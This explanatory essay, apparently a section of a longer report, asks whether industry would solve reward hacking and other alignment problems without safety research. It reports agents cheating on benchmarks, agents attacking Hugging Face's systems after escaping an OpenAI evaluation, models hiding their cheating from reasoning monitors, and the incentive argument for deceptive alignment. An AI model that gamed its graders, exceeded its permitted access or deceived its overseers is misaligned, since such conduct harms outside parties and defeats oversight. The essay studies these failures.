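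*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of work, with an opportunity to cheat planted in most of the tasks. One task asked an agent to work out where a photograph was taken, using only visual clues, but data attached to the image pointed to a file with the coordinates. An agent could notice this without penalty, but opening the file counted as cheating. Most of the researchers were at the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

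The AI security company Gray Swan also compared models across 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| CheatBench | 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 77.9% (Grok 4.7) |
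| Gray Swan's tests | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These ranges do not form a trend, because the tests give models different opportunities to cheat and count different actions as cheating. Comparisons on the same tasks are more informative. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and cheated less often when they found one. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of AISI's runs. The first figure comes from 475 runs, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points either way. Up to the middle of 2026, neither comparison shows the steady decline expected if companies were solving the problem as they improved their products.

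### Where companies had reduced cheating

The critics' case is stronger for the kinds of work that customers pay AI companies for. Across the nine CheatBench agents, the average cheating rate was 83% in mathematical research but 22% in software engineering, where the task was to repair a program without looking up the existing fix. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every creative-writing and knowledge-work task and in none of the software tasks. Companies sell coding agents to programmers, who can inspect the results, so developers may have worked hardest to reduce cheating in software. The test's design may also explain the lower rate, because the software tasks, unlike most of the others, did not include a planted clue that might encourage cheating.

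Some of the protection also comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and gives it standing instructions. When Phan and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in a general-purpose harness instead of Meta's own, its cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. The same change made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt, or an instruction to submit one's own work, could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work.

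OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. It credits changes that range from the training data to the grading. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits the results, meaning that a model may behave better because it recognizes a test.

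These measures resemble the ad hoc fixes that Amodei and colleagues, writing in 2016, expected engineers to use. They can make a product much better even if the underlying model would behave as before without them.

### Cheating that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) described the attack as reward hacking, an attempt to get the answers to the test. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told the magazine that the agents had kept to the goal they were given but pursued it in an unexpected way.

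Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their conclusions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, they found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic grader would judge them.

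OpenAI's analysis, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains why this was futile. Most of the agents already had the required answer but believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. The company also found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it.

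Task difficulty mattered here too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. As in the prime-number example, the agents had little chance of earning a reward by working honestly on these tasks.

A critic of safety research can fairly point out that this was not a commercial product. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the evaluation, and later found that ChatGPT's harness and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Commercial pressure therefore produced protections that probably would have helped. But OpenAI did not extend them to an internal evaluation with no customers, and some of the harm fell on another company. Critch's distinction between accidents and externalities predicts this pattern quite well.

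AISI has also reported that agents in its cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned actions against real systems. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm outside its tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, a common practice when evaluators want to measure the most a model can do.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

A company might tolerate a model taking an occasional shortcut in training if the effects stopped there. In 2024, safety researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science team studied how simple ways of gaming a task could develop into reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the reward itself. Phan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that rewarding the simpler behaviour can lead to the more serious one. They also describe a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which agents trained in deliberately flawed environments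 attacked outside systems in simulated evaluations to earn more reward.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training models on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour would keep the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. It used about 56,000 synthetic documents and a training environment built from 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a correct program would fail but a program that hard-coded the expected outputs would pass. A control version of the environment closed these loopholes. Training on the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

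It is unclear how far the effect extends in ordinary training. Making honest success impossible is a useful way to produce cheating, but commercial training presumably contains many tasks that models can solve properly. *Countdown-Code* also leaves open whether reward hacking learned in code carries over to other domains. If it does, fixing only the shortcuts that customers complain about would leave its other effects in place.

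### Who produced the mitigations

AI companies produced most of the known measures that act directly on their models. OpenAI says it had invested significantly in finding and patching reward hacks before the July attack. Since then, it has expanded its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders also reward the agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. It also paused some training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and said the cost and delay to its research were significant. It does not say which teams developed the measures, so it is unclear how much credit belongs to product engineers and how much to safety researchers.

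Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic also rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to win an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The Alignment Science team's work on reward tampering is a clearer case of a company safety team studying the problem, but it did not produce a finished remedy.

Groups outside the AI developers have mainly detected and measured cheating. AISI and METR look for it in records of what agents did. Hamin and Edelman, at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have described how agents can use their tools to cheat in evaluations. There is a market for some of this work. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now corrects its coding agent scores for reward gaming. Gray Swan developed 12 other safety tests with the chipmaker Nvidia, although it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control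 of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

Earlier accident research most visibly helped people recognize reward hacking and design tests for it. OpenAI's explanation of the July attack includes its decade-old example of a boat-racing agent that collected points instead of finishing the course. Phan and colleagues say their benchmark builds on earlier work, including DeepMind's gridworlds, with their hidden performance scores. But none of these accounts links a fix in a current product to a particular method from the 2016 programme. Patching a test that models have learned to exploit is ordinary engineering, and companies would almost certainly have done it without a theory of reward hacking.

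METR praised OpenAI for not training models against their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. If developers penalized a model for writing about cheating, it might learn to cheat without writing about it. This practice is harder to explain by commercial pressure, because it has little immediate value to customers and leaves embarrassing evidence for evaluators to find. Its purpose is to keep later misbehaviour visible, which is closer to safety researchers' concerns than to commercial ones.

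Monitoring has limits even with that restraint. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning and, when asked about it, described it as wrong less than half the time. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have caught the July activity more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it had improved those monitors with knowledge of that incident.

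### Difficulty or neglect

The persistence of reward hacking does not prove that companies neglected it, just as the lasting errors of self-driving cars do not prove neglect by their makers. AISI says that training models not to cheat "may not be easy", since evaluators had reported cheating in leading models more than a year earlier. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research, described a more fundamental difficulty. He said that developers reward what looks good to them, which inadvertently encourages models to lie and cheat, and that they have no way to make a model care about what people care about (MIT Technology Review, quoted in NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*).

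The large differences between companies are hard to explain by the difficulty of preventing reward hacking alone. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's comparison, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed its tests in 62.8% of cases, even though Google has plenty of money and researchers. Some developers have evidently found training methods that help, and others either have not found them or have not given them the same priority.

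Cheating rates can also fall quickly. On the nine CheatBench categories that involve agents, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of cases on average and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in about 11%. If the improvement is real, a determined effort could fix a large part of the problem. But Opus 5.5 still opened the forbidden proofs in 62% of the mathematical tasks, and Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

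*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, puts more of the blame on short-sightedness at OpenAI, although part of its account is speculative. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment", suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on short-sightedness. Customers pay for agents that keep trying when a task is hard, but persistence also encourages an agent to look for illegitimate routes when no honest one works. Commercial pressure therefore both discourages and encourages reward hacking, and it favours training on harder tasks, where shortcuts have the greatest advantage.

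Commercial pressure also works only on cheating that someone can detect. A customer will reject a program that fails on the hundredth prime, but may accept a plausible market analysis that an agent copied from a competitor. Outside measurement can strengthen that pressure by letting buyers compare products, as IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* discusses. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models evading their monitors had been a "mainly theoretical" concern in AI safety until recently. Someone had to keep working on that problem in the years before it cost companies money.

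The record supports the claim that industry would work on reward hacking, but not that it would solve it in time. OpenAI had agents capable of attacking another company before it had a reliable way to keep them from cheating. The chance that industry has a method in time, p in the earlier illustrative model, should therefore be well below 1 for this problem. Safety research could then add something, though a decade of it had not produced a reliable method either.

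Further progress may be hard to verify. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, because this suggested the company would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models show far fewer faults, METR thinks they may have learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Those investigations would examine how training produced the behaviour, which a falling cheating rate cannot show.

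## What makes a problem specific to alignment

A coding agent that hard-codes the answers to its tests may have misunderstood the task, or it may have understood that the user wanted a working program and cheated anyway. Many alignment researchers think the second failure belongs to a separate class of problems that making better products will not solve. Four criteria for such problems recur in their writing: the system knows what people want and does something else, nobody can see the failure, a single failure would be intolerable, or the failure appears only in systems more capable than today's.

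### Trying to do what people want

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives the best-known version of the first criterion, that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano later called this intent alignment, for example in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021).

The definition depends on a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to please. An aligned system can also cause harmful side effects because it does not foresee them or does not know that anyone would mind. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. He preferred this narrow definition because broader ones include problems that he considered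 much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

The definition covers some cases of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and excludes others. A speech recogniser that fails on an unfamiliar accent is not misaligned, and a cleaning robot that breaks a vase is misaligned only if it knows that its owner would object. The boat-racing agent in DeepMind's gridworlds had no information about what its designers wanted beyond its reward, so it could hardly have knowingly acted against their wishes. The criterion is easier to apply to language models because they can often describe what a user wants.

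Christiano's definition is still hard to apply. He called it "extremely imprecise" because it is unclear what "trying" and "wants" mean for an AI system. Researchers cannot simply treat the training objective as the system's motive, because the two can differ, just as few people make reproductive fitness their aim even though evolution selected humans for it.

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) proposes first testing whether the model knew that OpenAI did not want it to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could tell the model that researchers will closely monitor the evaluation, then check whether it attacks less often. If it does, that would suggest the model knew the attacks were unwelcome. Otherwise, the model might not have known, might not have cared, or might not have believed that anyone was watching.

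Even a clear result would be little help in predicting whether companies will fix the problem, because customers who pay for a program want it to work whether the agent that broke it was confused or dishonest.

### Learned goals that differ from the training objective

A system could learn to pursue the wrong objective even if its designers wrote a perfect training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

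Training is an optimizer too, since it searches for network parameters that score well on the training objective. The network it finds may itself be an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's goal is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training, rather than one a programmer wrote.

Two gaps can therefore open between what people intend and what the system pursues. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the programmers' intentions and the training objective, and inner alignment means closing the one between the training objective and the learned goal. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door.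 The CoinRun experiment later demonstrated this kind of failure, although it did not show that the agent searched internally for ways to reach a goal.

Hubinger and colleagues called the red-door failure "a potentially dangerous robustness problem". In their influential account, part of inner alignment therefore falls under robustness, a topic on the 2016 list.

Designers can fix the maze by painting some of the doors blue. Deceptive alignment is a harder case because more varied training may not help. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explain in *Deceptive Alignment* that a network with enough varied training may learn exactly what the training objective is without adopting it as its own goal. If it has also learned that training will modify it when it scores poorly, it has a reason to score well for the time being.

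A model can have an incentive to behave well in training and act on its own goal later. Suppose it gains 1 unit of what it wants each time it acts on that goal. If it does so in training, the next update removes the goal, so it gains only 1 unit. If it behaves well for 20 training episodes and then acts on its goal 1,000 times in use, it gains 1,000 units. This applies only to a model that cares about what happens after the current episode and can tell training from use. In 2023, Christiano considered it an open empirical question whether deceptive alignment would emerge despite simple countermeasures. He thought existing arguments made it plausible but could not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

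### Failures that nobody can see

If a model hides its goal, its developer sees very little to correct. If an ordinary model fails once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 tests is above 99.99%. If another model recognizes 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at the same rate elsewhere, only 100 tests can reveal a failure, and the chance of seeing one falls to about 9.5%. If the model recognizes every test, more tests of this kind won't reveal the problem.

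Of the four criteria, this one most directly weakens the claim that industry would do the work anyway, because a hidden failure produces no complaints or bad test results until it does damage. But failures can also be hidden without deception. When Christiano defended RLHF in 2023, he listed further work he considered worthwhile, including training systems to answer correctly where people cannot easily judge the answers and no other feedback exists. A wrong answer in such a case may be an ordinary mistake, but users still won't know to complain.

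The same list included cases where a model "knows" something it does not tell people, or "knows" what they want but does something else. Christiano was willing to include mundane examples, such as obvious untruths, if researchers could show that the cause was misalignment rather than ignorance.

### Failures that nobody can afford, or that have not happened yet

Another item on Christiano's list was robustness where failures are too rare to appear in the training data. If a failure occurs once in a million cases and a company fine-tunes its model on 50,000 examples, the data have about a 5% chance of containing even one instance. Researchers can study this by deliberately providing very little data on artificial tasks.

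A reviewer of one attempt to define alignment research said the difference was between fragile and robust methods. Fragile methods are enough if engineers can repair a system after each failure until the result is satisfactory, but they need robust methods if even one failure would be unacceptable. This criterion separates some safety work from ordinary product development, though it has little to do with a system's aims. A controller that could destroy a power grid by misreading a sensor meets the criterion without pursuing any wrong goal, and makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors have long faced similar demands.

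The last criterion is that present systems do not have the problem. Joe Carlsmith, for example, addresses a version of the alignment problem for "full-blown superintelligences". A company might have no commercial reason to start work on such a problem now, but the criterion stops applying once a system has the problem. The company may then have every reason to work on it, and what matters is whether there is time to solve it before a disaster. Christiano wanted researchers to create small examples in advance, such as agents that behave well until they have a chance to seize their reward.

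Work on present systems may also affect later ones directly. In a comment on a 2026 post, one researcher argued that if AI systems soon help build their successors, the alignment of current models matters a great deal. On that view, ordinary safety work at a company could help align superintelligence, even if nobody designed it to.

### Ngo's definition

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to replace such lists with a general definition. He thought "alignment" and "capabilities" worked well as properties of AI systems but badly as labels for research, because a discovery's uses are hard to predict and researchers who expect different dangers disagree about which effects are good. He also said that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research in the sense that matters for very powerful AI. It improves performance in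 narrow areas, so he called it applications research.

He proposed judging research by its methods instead. He asked whether it aims to improve average behaviour or prevent the worst behaviour, and whether it aims to make something work, study behaviour scientifically, or study the cognition behind the behaviour. His table gives an example of each combination. He compared most machine-learning researchers to the behaviourist psychologists of the 1950s, who explained animal behaviour by reward and punishment and avoided claims about animals' minds.

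| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control means preventing a system from doing harm even if it has bad aims, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations inside a network. Ngo defined alignment research as work near the bottom right of the table and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum in between.

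The definition explains why safety researchers can disagree about adversarial robustness, which is at the worst-case end of one scale and the engineering end of the other. It also reflects Hubinger and colleagues' finding that a system's behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether it is an optimizer. But it does not separate research that advances capabilities from research that does not. Agent foundations is Ngo's clearest example of alignment research, yet he noted that MIRI kept some of its work on it secret for fear of advancing capabilities.

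The table also doesn't show what companies will pay for, since some have commercial reasons to do worst-case work. Ngo's comparison with computer security suggests that they do it badly unless some team has it as a main priority, because they are under constant pressure to give up worst-case performance for better average performance. This is a reason to expect companies to do some of this work, but too little.

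Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, later listed "alignment research" and "scheming" (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals) among concepts he considered too vague or confused for clear thinking about advanced AI. He also criticized "goal misgeneralization" because training data often do not determine which generalization is correct. One commenter replied that researchers in practice treat scheming as a matter of degree, and that empirical work on honesty should not have to wait for a settled definition.

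### Scalable oversight

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) included scalable oversight in its list of accident problems, but researchers now use the name for two different problems. In the original one, people could judge the work correctly, but having them do it often enough was too expensive. A company has an obvious reason to reduce that cost, since it pays for the human judgements.

The newer difficulty is that people may be unable to judge the work. If a model writes a long market analysis that its client cannot check, the client may prefer a convincing wrong answer to an awkward correct one. A company that trains on such preferences will make its product more persuasive, and customer satisfaction may rise. This problem meets the invisibility criterion, and commercial pressure could make it worse.

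The same techniques may help with both alignment and capabilities. Ngo expected oversight methods to catch misbehaviour and also to become important for producing training data, as people find it harder to label a model's outputs correctly without help. He cited a study in which language models acting as critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Finding those errors had clear commercial value because it improved the data. But a company could improve its data this way for years without learning whether critics remain reliable when no person can confirm the errors.

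### Interpretability

Interpretability is an awkward case for anyone who objects to research merely because companies want it. Critch predicted that it would be little neglected by 2030 because companies would want it for product development. His reasoning about robustness implies that interpretability would also bring deployment forward. Yet he rated it highly for helpfulness and called it a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move".

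His reasons were that developers would misjudge their systems less often, that outsiders could hold companies accountable before serious harm occurred, and that rival institutions could verify enough about each other's AI to cooperate. He thought the last might matter most because it could make international treaties possible. He also said he might lose enthusiasm if all the work came to serve commercial or military aims.

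Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted part of this reasoning in a comment under Critch's post. Established companies can shape regulations to keep out competitors, and well-meaning regulators may not understand what they regulate, so more accountability does not always mean more safety. Researchers should therefore be selective about which political demands they make easier to meet.

Interpretability is a set of tools, so whether it is specific to alignment depends on what people use it to find. Customers will pay for an engineer to find out why a model keeps inventing citations, but there may be no customer for an auditor's search for a goal that has never affected the model's behaviour. Some tools can serve both purposes, but a company could stop improving them once they are good enough for the engineer. A low neglect score in 2030 would therefore mean that companies had made technical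 progress, but not that their tools could find a hidden goal. Ngo also noted that researchers can use interpretability to make a model behave more capably through activation steering, which alters the signals inside a network while it runs.

### Deceptive behaviour after customers notice it

Companies now report some forms of deceptive behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. A skeptic could conclude that industry has taken over this part of alignment research.

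Evaluations can reveal an alignment problem, but they don't solve it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the "orthodox alignment problems" that each line of research it covers could help with. For evaluations, which the review estimated to employ more than 100 full-time researchers, the entry is "none; a barometer for risk". This is somewhat severe, since a developer who measures deception can tell whether a remedy reduces it.

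The phrase "alignment-specific problem" combines a claim about what causes a problem with a claim about companies' incentives to fix it. When customers notice that a model lies to them, the company has more reason to fix the lying, but its cause may be unchanged. Suppose an agent lies in 100 of 10,000 tasks and the company catches 80 of the lies. If the company then trains the agent until it finds no more lies, the agent may still tell the kinds of lies the company missed.

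| Effect of the training | Lies the company catches | Lies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes honest | 0 | 0 |
| The agent stops telling only the kinds of lies that the company caught | 0 | 20 |
| It also replaces a quarter of those lies with ones that are harder to catch | 0 | 40 |

In all three cases, the company has the same records and the same reason to stop. Fixing the visible part of the problem has become ordinary product work, while the rest is as specific to alignment as before and harder to study. Better detection turns more of the problem into product work. If an interpretability tool exposed the remaining 40 lies, customers would want them fixed too, and some alignment researchers could reasonably turn to something else.

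### Critch's extension to alignment

Critch also criticized work on alignment, which he defined as getting a system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. He distinguished alignment from existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He wrote that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety" because, like preference learning, they speed up deployment and leave less time for treaties. He thought the value of current technical work on alignment was mainly educational.

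The argument from faster deployment may seem to prove too much. An assistant that reliably tried to do what its owner wanted would be worth more to a company than almost any gain in accuracy. If faster deployment is reason enough to reject robustness research, it is also reason enough to reject interpretability and research on hidden goals, including work that critics of the 2016 programme usually recommend instead. A critic who relies on this argument alone can recommend almost nothing except research that never becomes useful.

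Critch can avoid this difficulty because he accepted the conclusion for alignment and gave a separate reason to exempt interpretability. He did not think that helping each person or company get what they want makes society safer. Perfectly obedient systems could still compete, conflict and change the world faster than anyone could govern it. In the Flash Crash, trading programs did damage by reacting to one another, without any of them having to disobey its owner. In a reply under his post, Critch said that systems must also fit into society by being transparent and recognizably fair and beneficial. He put the largest share of his probability of existential catastrophe on causes other than individual systems misaligned with their users or creators.

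Christiano answered that alignment directly reduces a danger. It seems plausible that AI systems will try to do things nobody wants, and that this will be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to cause this. He also thought that aligned systems could help people negotiate agreements, and that firms and governments could use them through existing institutions.

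Nisan added an argument that meets Critch's standard. If better alignment techniques exist, governments can more credibly demand that companies not sell products that do things no one wants. Computational social choice, which Critch rated highly, may also depend on alignment. Before anyone can build an agent that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third, someone has to build one that does what a single person wants.

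The disagreement is therefore largely about how much risk comes from individual systems with the wrong aims, and what would happen without extra effort. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, listed considerations that could decide it. Researchers should work on aligning AI with society as a whole if industry will align individual systems in time anyway, but they should work on individual systems first if aligning those makes the societal problem easy.

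Critch's estimate of where the risk lies does not determine whether the research is worth doing, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose catastrophic risk is 10 percentage points, with 4 from misaligned individual systems and 6 from everything else. A method that removes a quarter of the risk from misaligned individual systems lowers the total by 1 point. If it also brings dangerous AI 60 days closer, at the invented rate of 0.005 points per day, it adds 0.3 points. The research is well worth doing if industry would never have had the method in time, even though most of the risk lies elsewhere. If there is an 80% chance that industry would have had it in time, the expected benefit falls to 0.2 points and the research does net harm, unless people learn enough from having the method early to make up the difference. Industry is less likely to develop a method in time if it addresses failures that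 companies cannot see than if it addresses failures that customers report.

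## How researchers and funders changed direction

If funders had accepted this reasoning, we would expect them to have moved money from research on failures that customers report to research on failures that companies cannot see. Some of the money did move this way, but funders also change direction when the technology changes or when they hire people with other interests, so their stated reasons matter as much as their grants.

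Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published many of its reasons. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures.

### Accident research in 2016

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, announced in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the gravest dangers were misuse and accidents, and he wanted to fund technical work on accidents. His examples included reward hacking, side effects and distribution shift, all of which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" soon covered.

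Karnofsky considered this work neglected. Some private laboratories had expressed informal interest, but academic culture gave researchers little incentive to think about the risks. He meant research aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, so his claim is compatible with the large literature on robustness that already existed, most of which had other purposes.

He also anticipated the criticism four years before Critch's post. He noted that well-funded laboratories and many researchers had shown interest, and that they might "end up pursuing essentially all relevant angles", which would have made philanthropy unnecessary. He went ahead partly because he wanted more technically trained people to think about the risks, which he believed could be valuable even if the particular projects were not. In the earlier formula, this is close to a bet on L, the value of what people learn by starting early.

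Karnofsky thought that rapid, unexpected progress could make the risks worse. But he expected AI progress to have mostly good effects, and he objected to early regulation partly because it might slow AI down. He therefore had little reason to reject a project just because it made AI more capable.

On 22 June 2016, he recommended the new paper by Amodei and colleagues as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be "most excited to fund". Four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of the organization, so his recommendation was not independent. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) of the Future of Life Institute called the problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She was delighted that industrial laboratories were leading the work. Critics later treated the laboratories' leading role as a sign that safety researchers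 were not needed.

The sums were still small. That September, the article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk at about $7.5 million.

Open Philanthropy also did not favour a topic just because industry ignored it. According to a summary of its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), it gave MIRI $500,000 despite reservations about the research. Its technical advisers thought that MIRI's work on agent foundations had less potential to reduce risk than other research directions, and was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values early on.

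### Grants for adversarial robustness

Open Philanthropy soon replaced the term "accidents" with "misalignment". In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), its programme officer for AI, divided the field into strategic risks, which depend on how governments and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI, and misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems reliably do what people want. But Open Philanthropy had not dropped the older subject, as it was still making new grants for robustness four years later.

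Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Madry's research on adversarial robustness at MIT. It gave Dawn Song at Berkeley $330,000 for similar work and recommended the same amount for Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Robin Jia received $320,000 in August 2021 to study adversarial robustness and generalization to unfamiliar data, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*.

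Open Philanthropy also renewed its support for some researchers. It first funded Aditi Raghunathan's research in August 2021 and later recommended another $343,235 for her work on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon. It first supported Cihang Xie at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in January 2021, and Xie later received another $114,000 to pay for two graduate students.

These six grants total $2.87 million, excluding the first awards to Raghunathan and Xie. The renewals are evidence that Open Philanthropy had not given up on robustness, since a funder convinced that industry would do the work would have had little reason to pay for more of it. The money went to university specialists, who might have found other sponsors for some of the same research. Open Philanthropy described several of the grants as supporting robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". This explains why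 it valued the topic, but not what it thought would happen without its money.

### The 2021 request for alignment projects

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* no longer gave robustness and safe exploration a heading of their own. abergal posted the forum version, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, on 28 October 2021. Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years to work on one of four topics: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI.

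Open Philanthropy explained these choices by describing how training on human judgements could fail. People may be unable to evaluate complicated behaviour, or a system may deceive them. The request also listed goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment. Applicants had to explain how their projects would help prevent such failures or otherwise reduce the chance that AI systems take control from people. Open Philanthropy gave these dangers as its reasons and did not say that industry would take care of robustness.

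It did not try to avoid advances in capabilities either. It particularly welcomed feedback methods that could train models to do tasks that would otherwise be difficult for them, and it wanted honest models that still performed well on standard benchmarks. It also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's commercial models.

Earlier that year, an Open Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity, had discussed the criticism at length. They proposed taking existing language models that seemed to contain more knowledge than their outputs showed, and training them to be as helpful as possible on tasks where people struggle to judge the results. They conceded that this work looked a lot like product development and asked whether companies would do it anyway.

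They answered that a company would do an easier version. It would choose tasks where ordinary human examples are good enough, use fixes that work for only one product, or build a bigger model. A safety researcher could keep the model the same size and deliberately make supervision difficult. For example, people who cannot program might train a coding model, with whatever help other models can give them, and try to match the results that expert programmers get. A company would just hire the programmers, so the exercise is useful mainly as practice for a time when no human expert is good enough.

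The staff member guessed that if Christiano had not led OpenAI's 2020 project on summarizing text, a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality would have taken another year or so. They also questioned whether a neglected topic is always the better choice. In an empty field, a newcomer has no mentor, no one to hire and no audience, so an additional researcher may achieve more once a few others are there. On this view, a little commercial interest can make a topic more attractive to a safety researcher.

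They were not very worried about speeding up AI. The field as a whole received tens of billions of dollars a year, roughly 100 times as much as the kind of work they proposed. Each dollar spent on this work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it sped up the work itself. They thought this was unlikely, but Habryka's later estimate for ChatGPT implies that it can happen. If RLHF accounted for half of a $10 billion effect, the early RLHF research had that much leverage as long as it cost less than $50 million.

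The staff member admitted that they were somewhat less enthusiastic because of the danger of exciting investors, largely out of deference to people who worried about it more. The criticism had clearly reached someone at the funder, but it did not change their conclusion.

They had two other reasons, independent of what industry would do, for preferring this work to older kinds of accident research. They doubted that results from gridworlds and games would carry over to much more capable systems. They also thought people worked on robustness and interpretability for so many purposes that newcomers had trouble finding the parts most relevant to existential risk.

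Similarly, in the human feedback section of the 2021 request, Ajeya Cotra sought ways to improve on "naive human feedback", such as helping non-experts evaluate legal or medical advice. Collecting more ratings for a chatbot would not have qualified. This choice matches what critics recommended, since the funder left the version with the most obvious commercial use to others.

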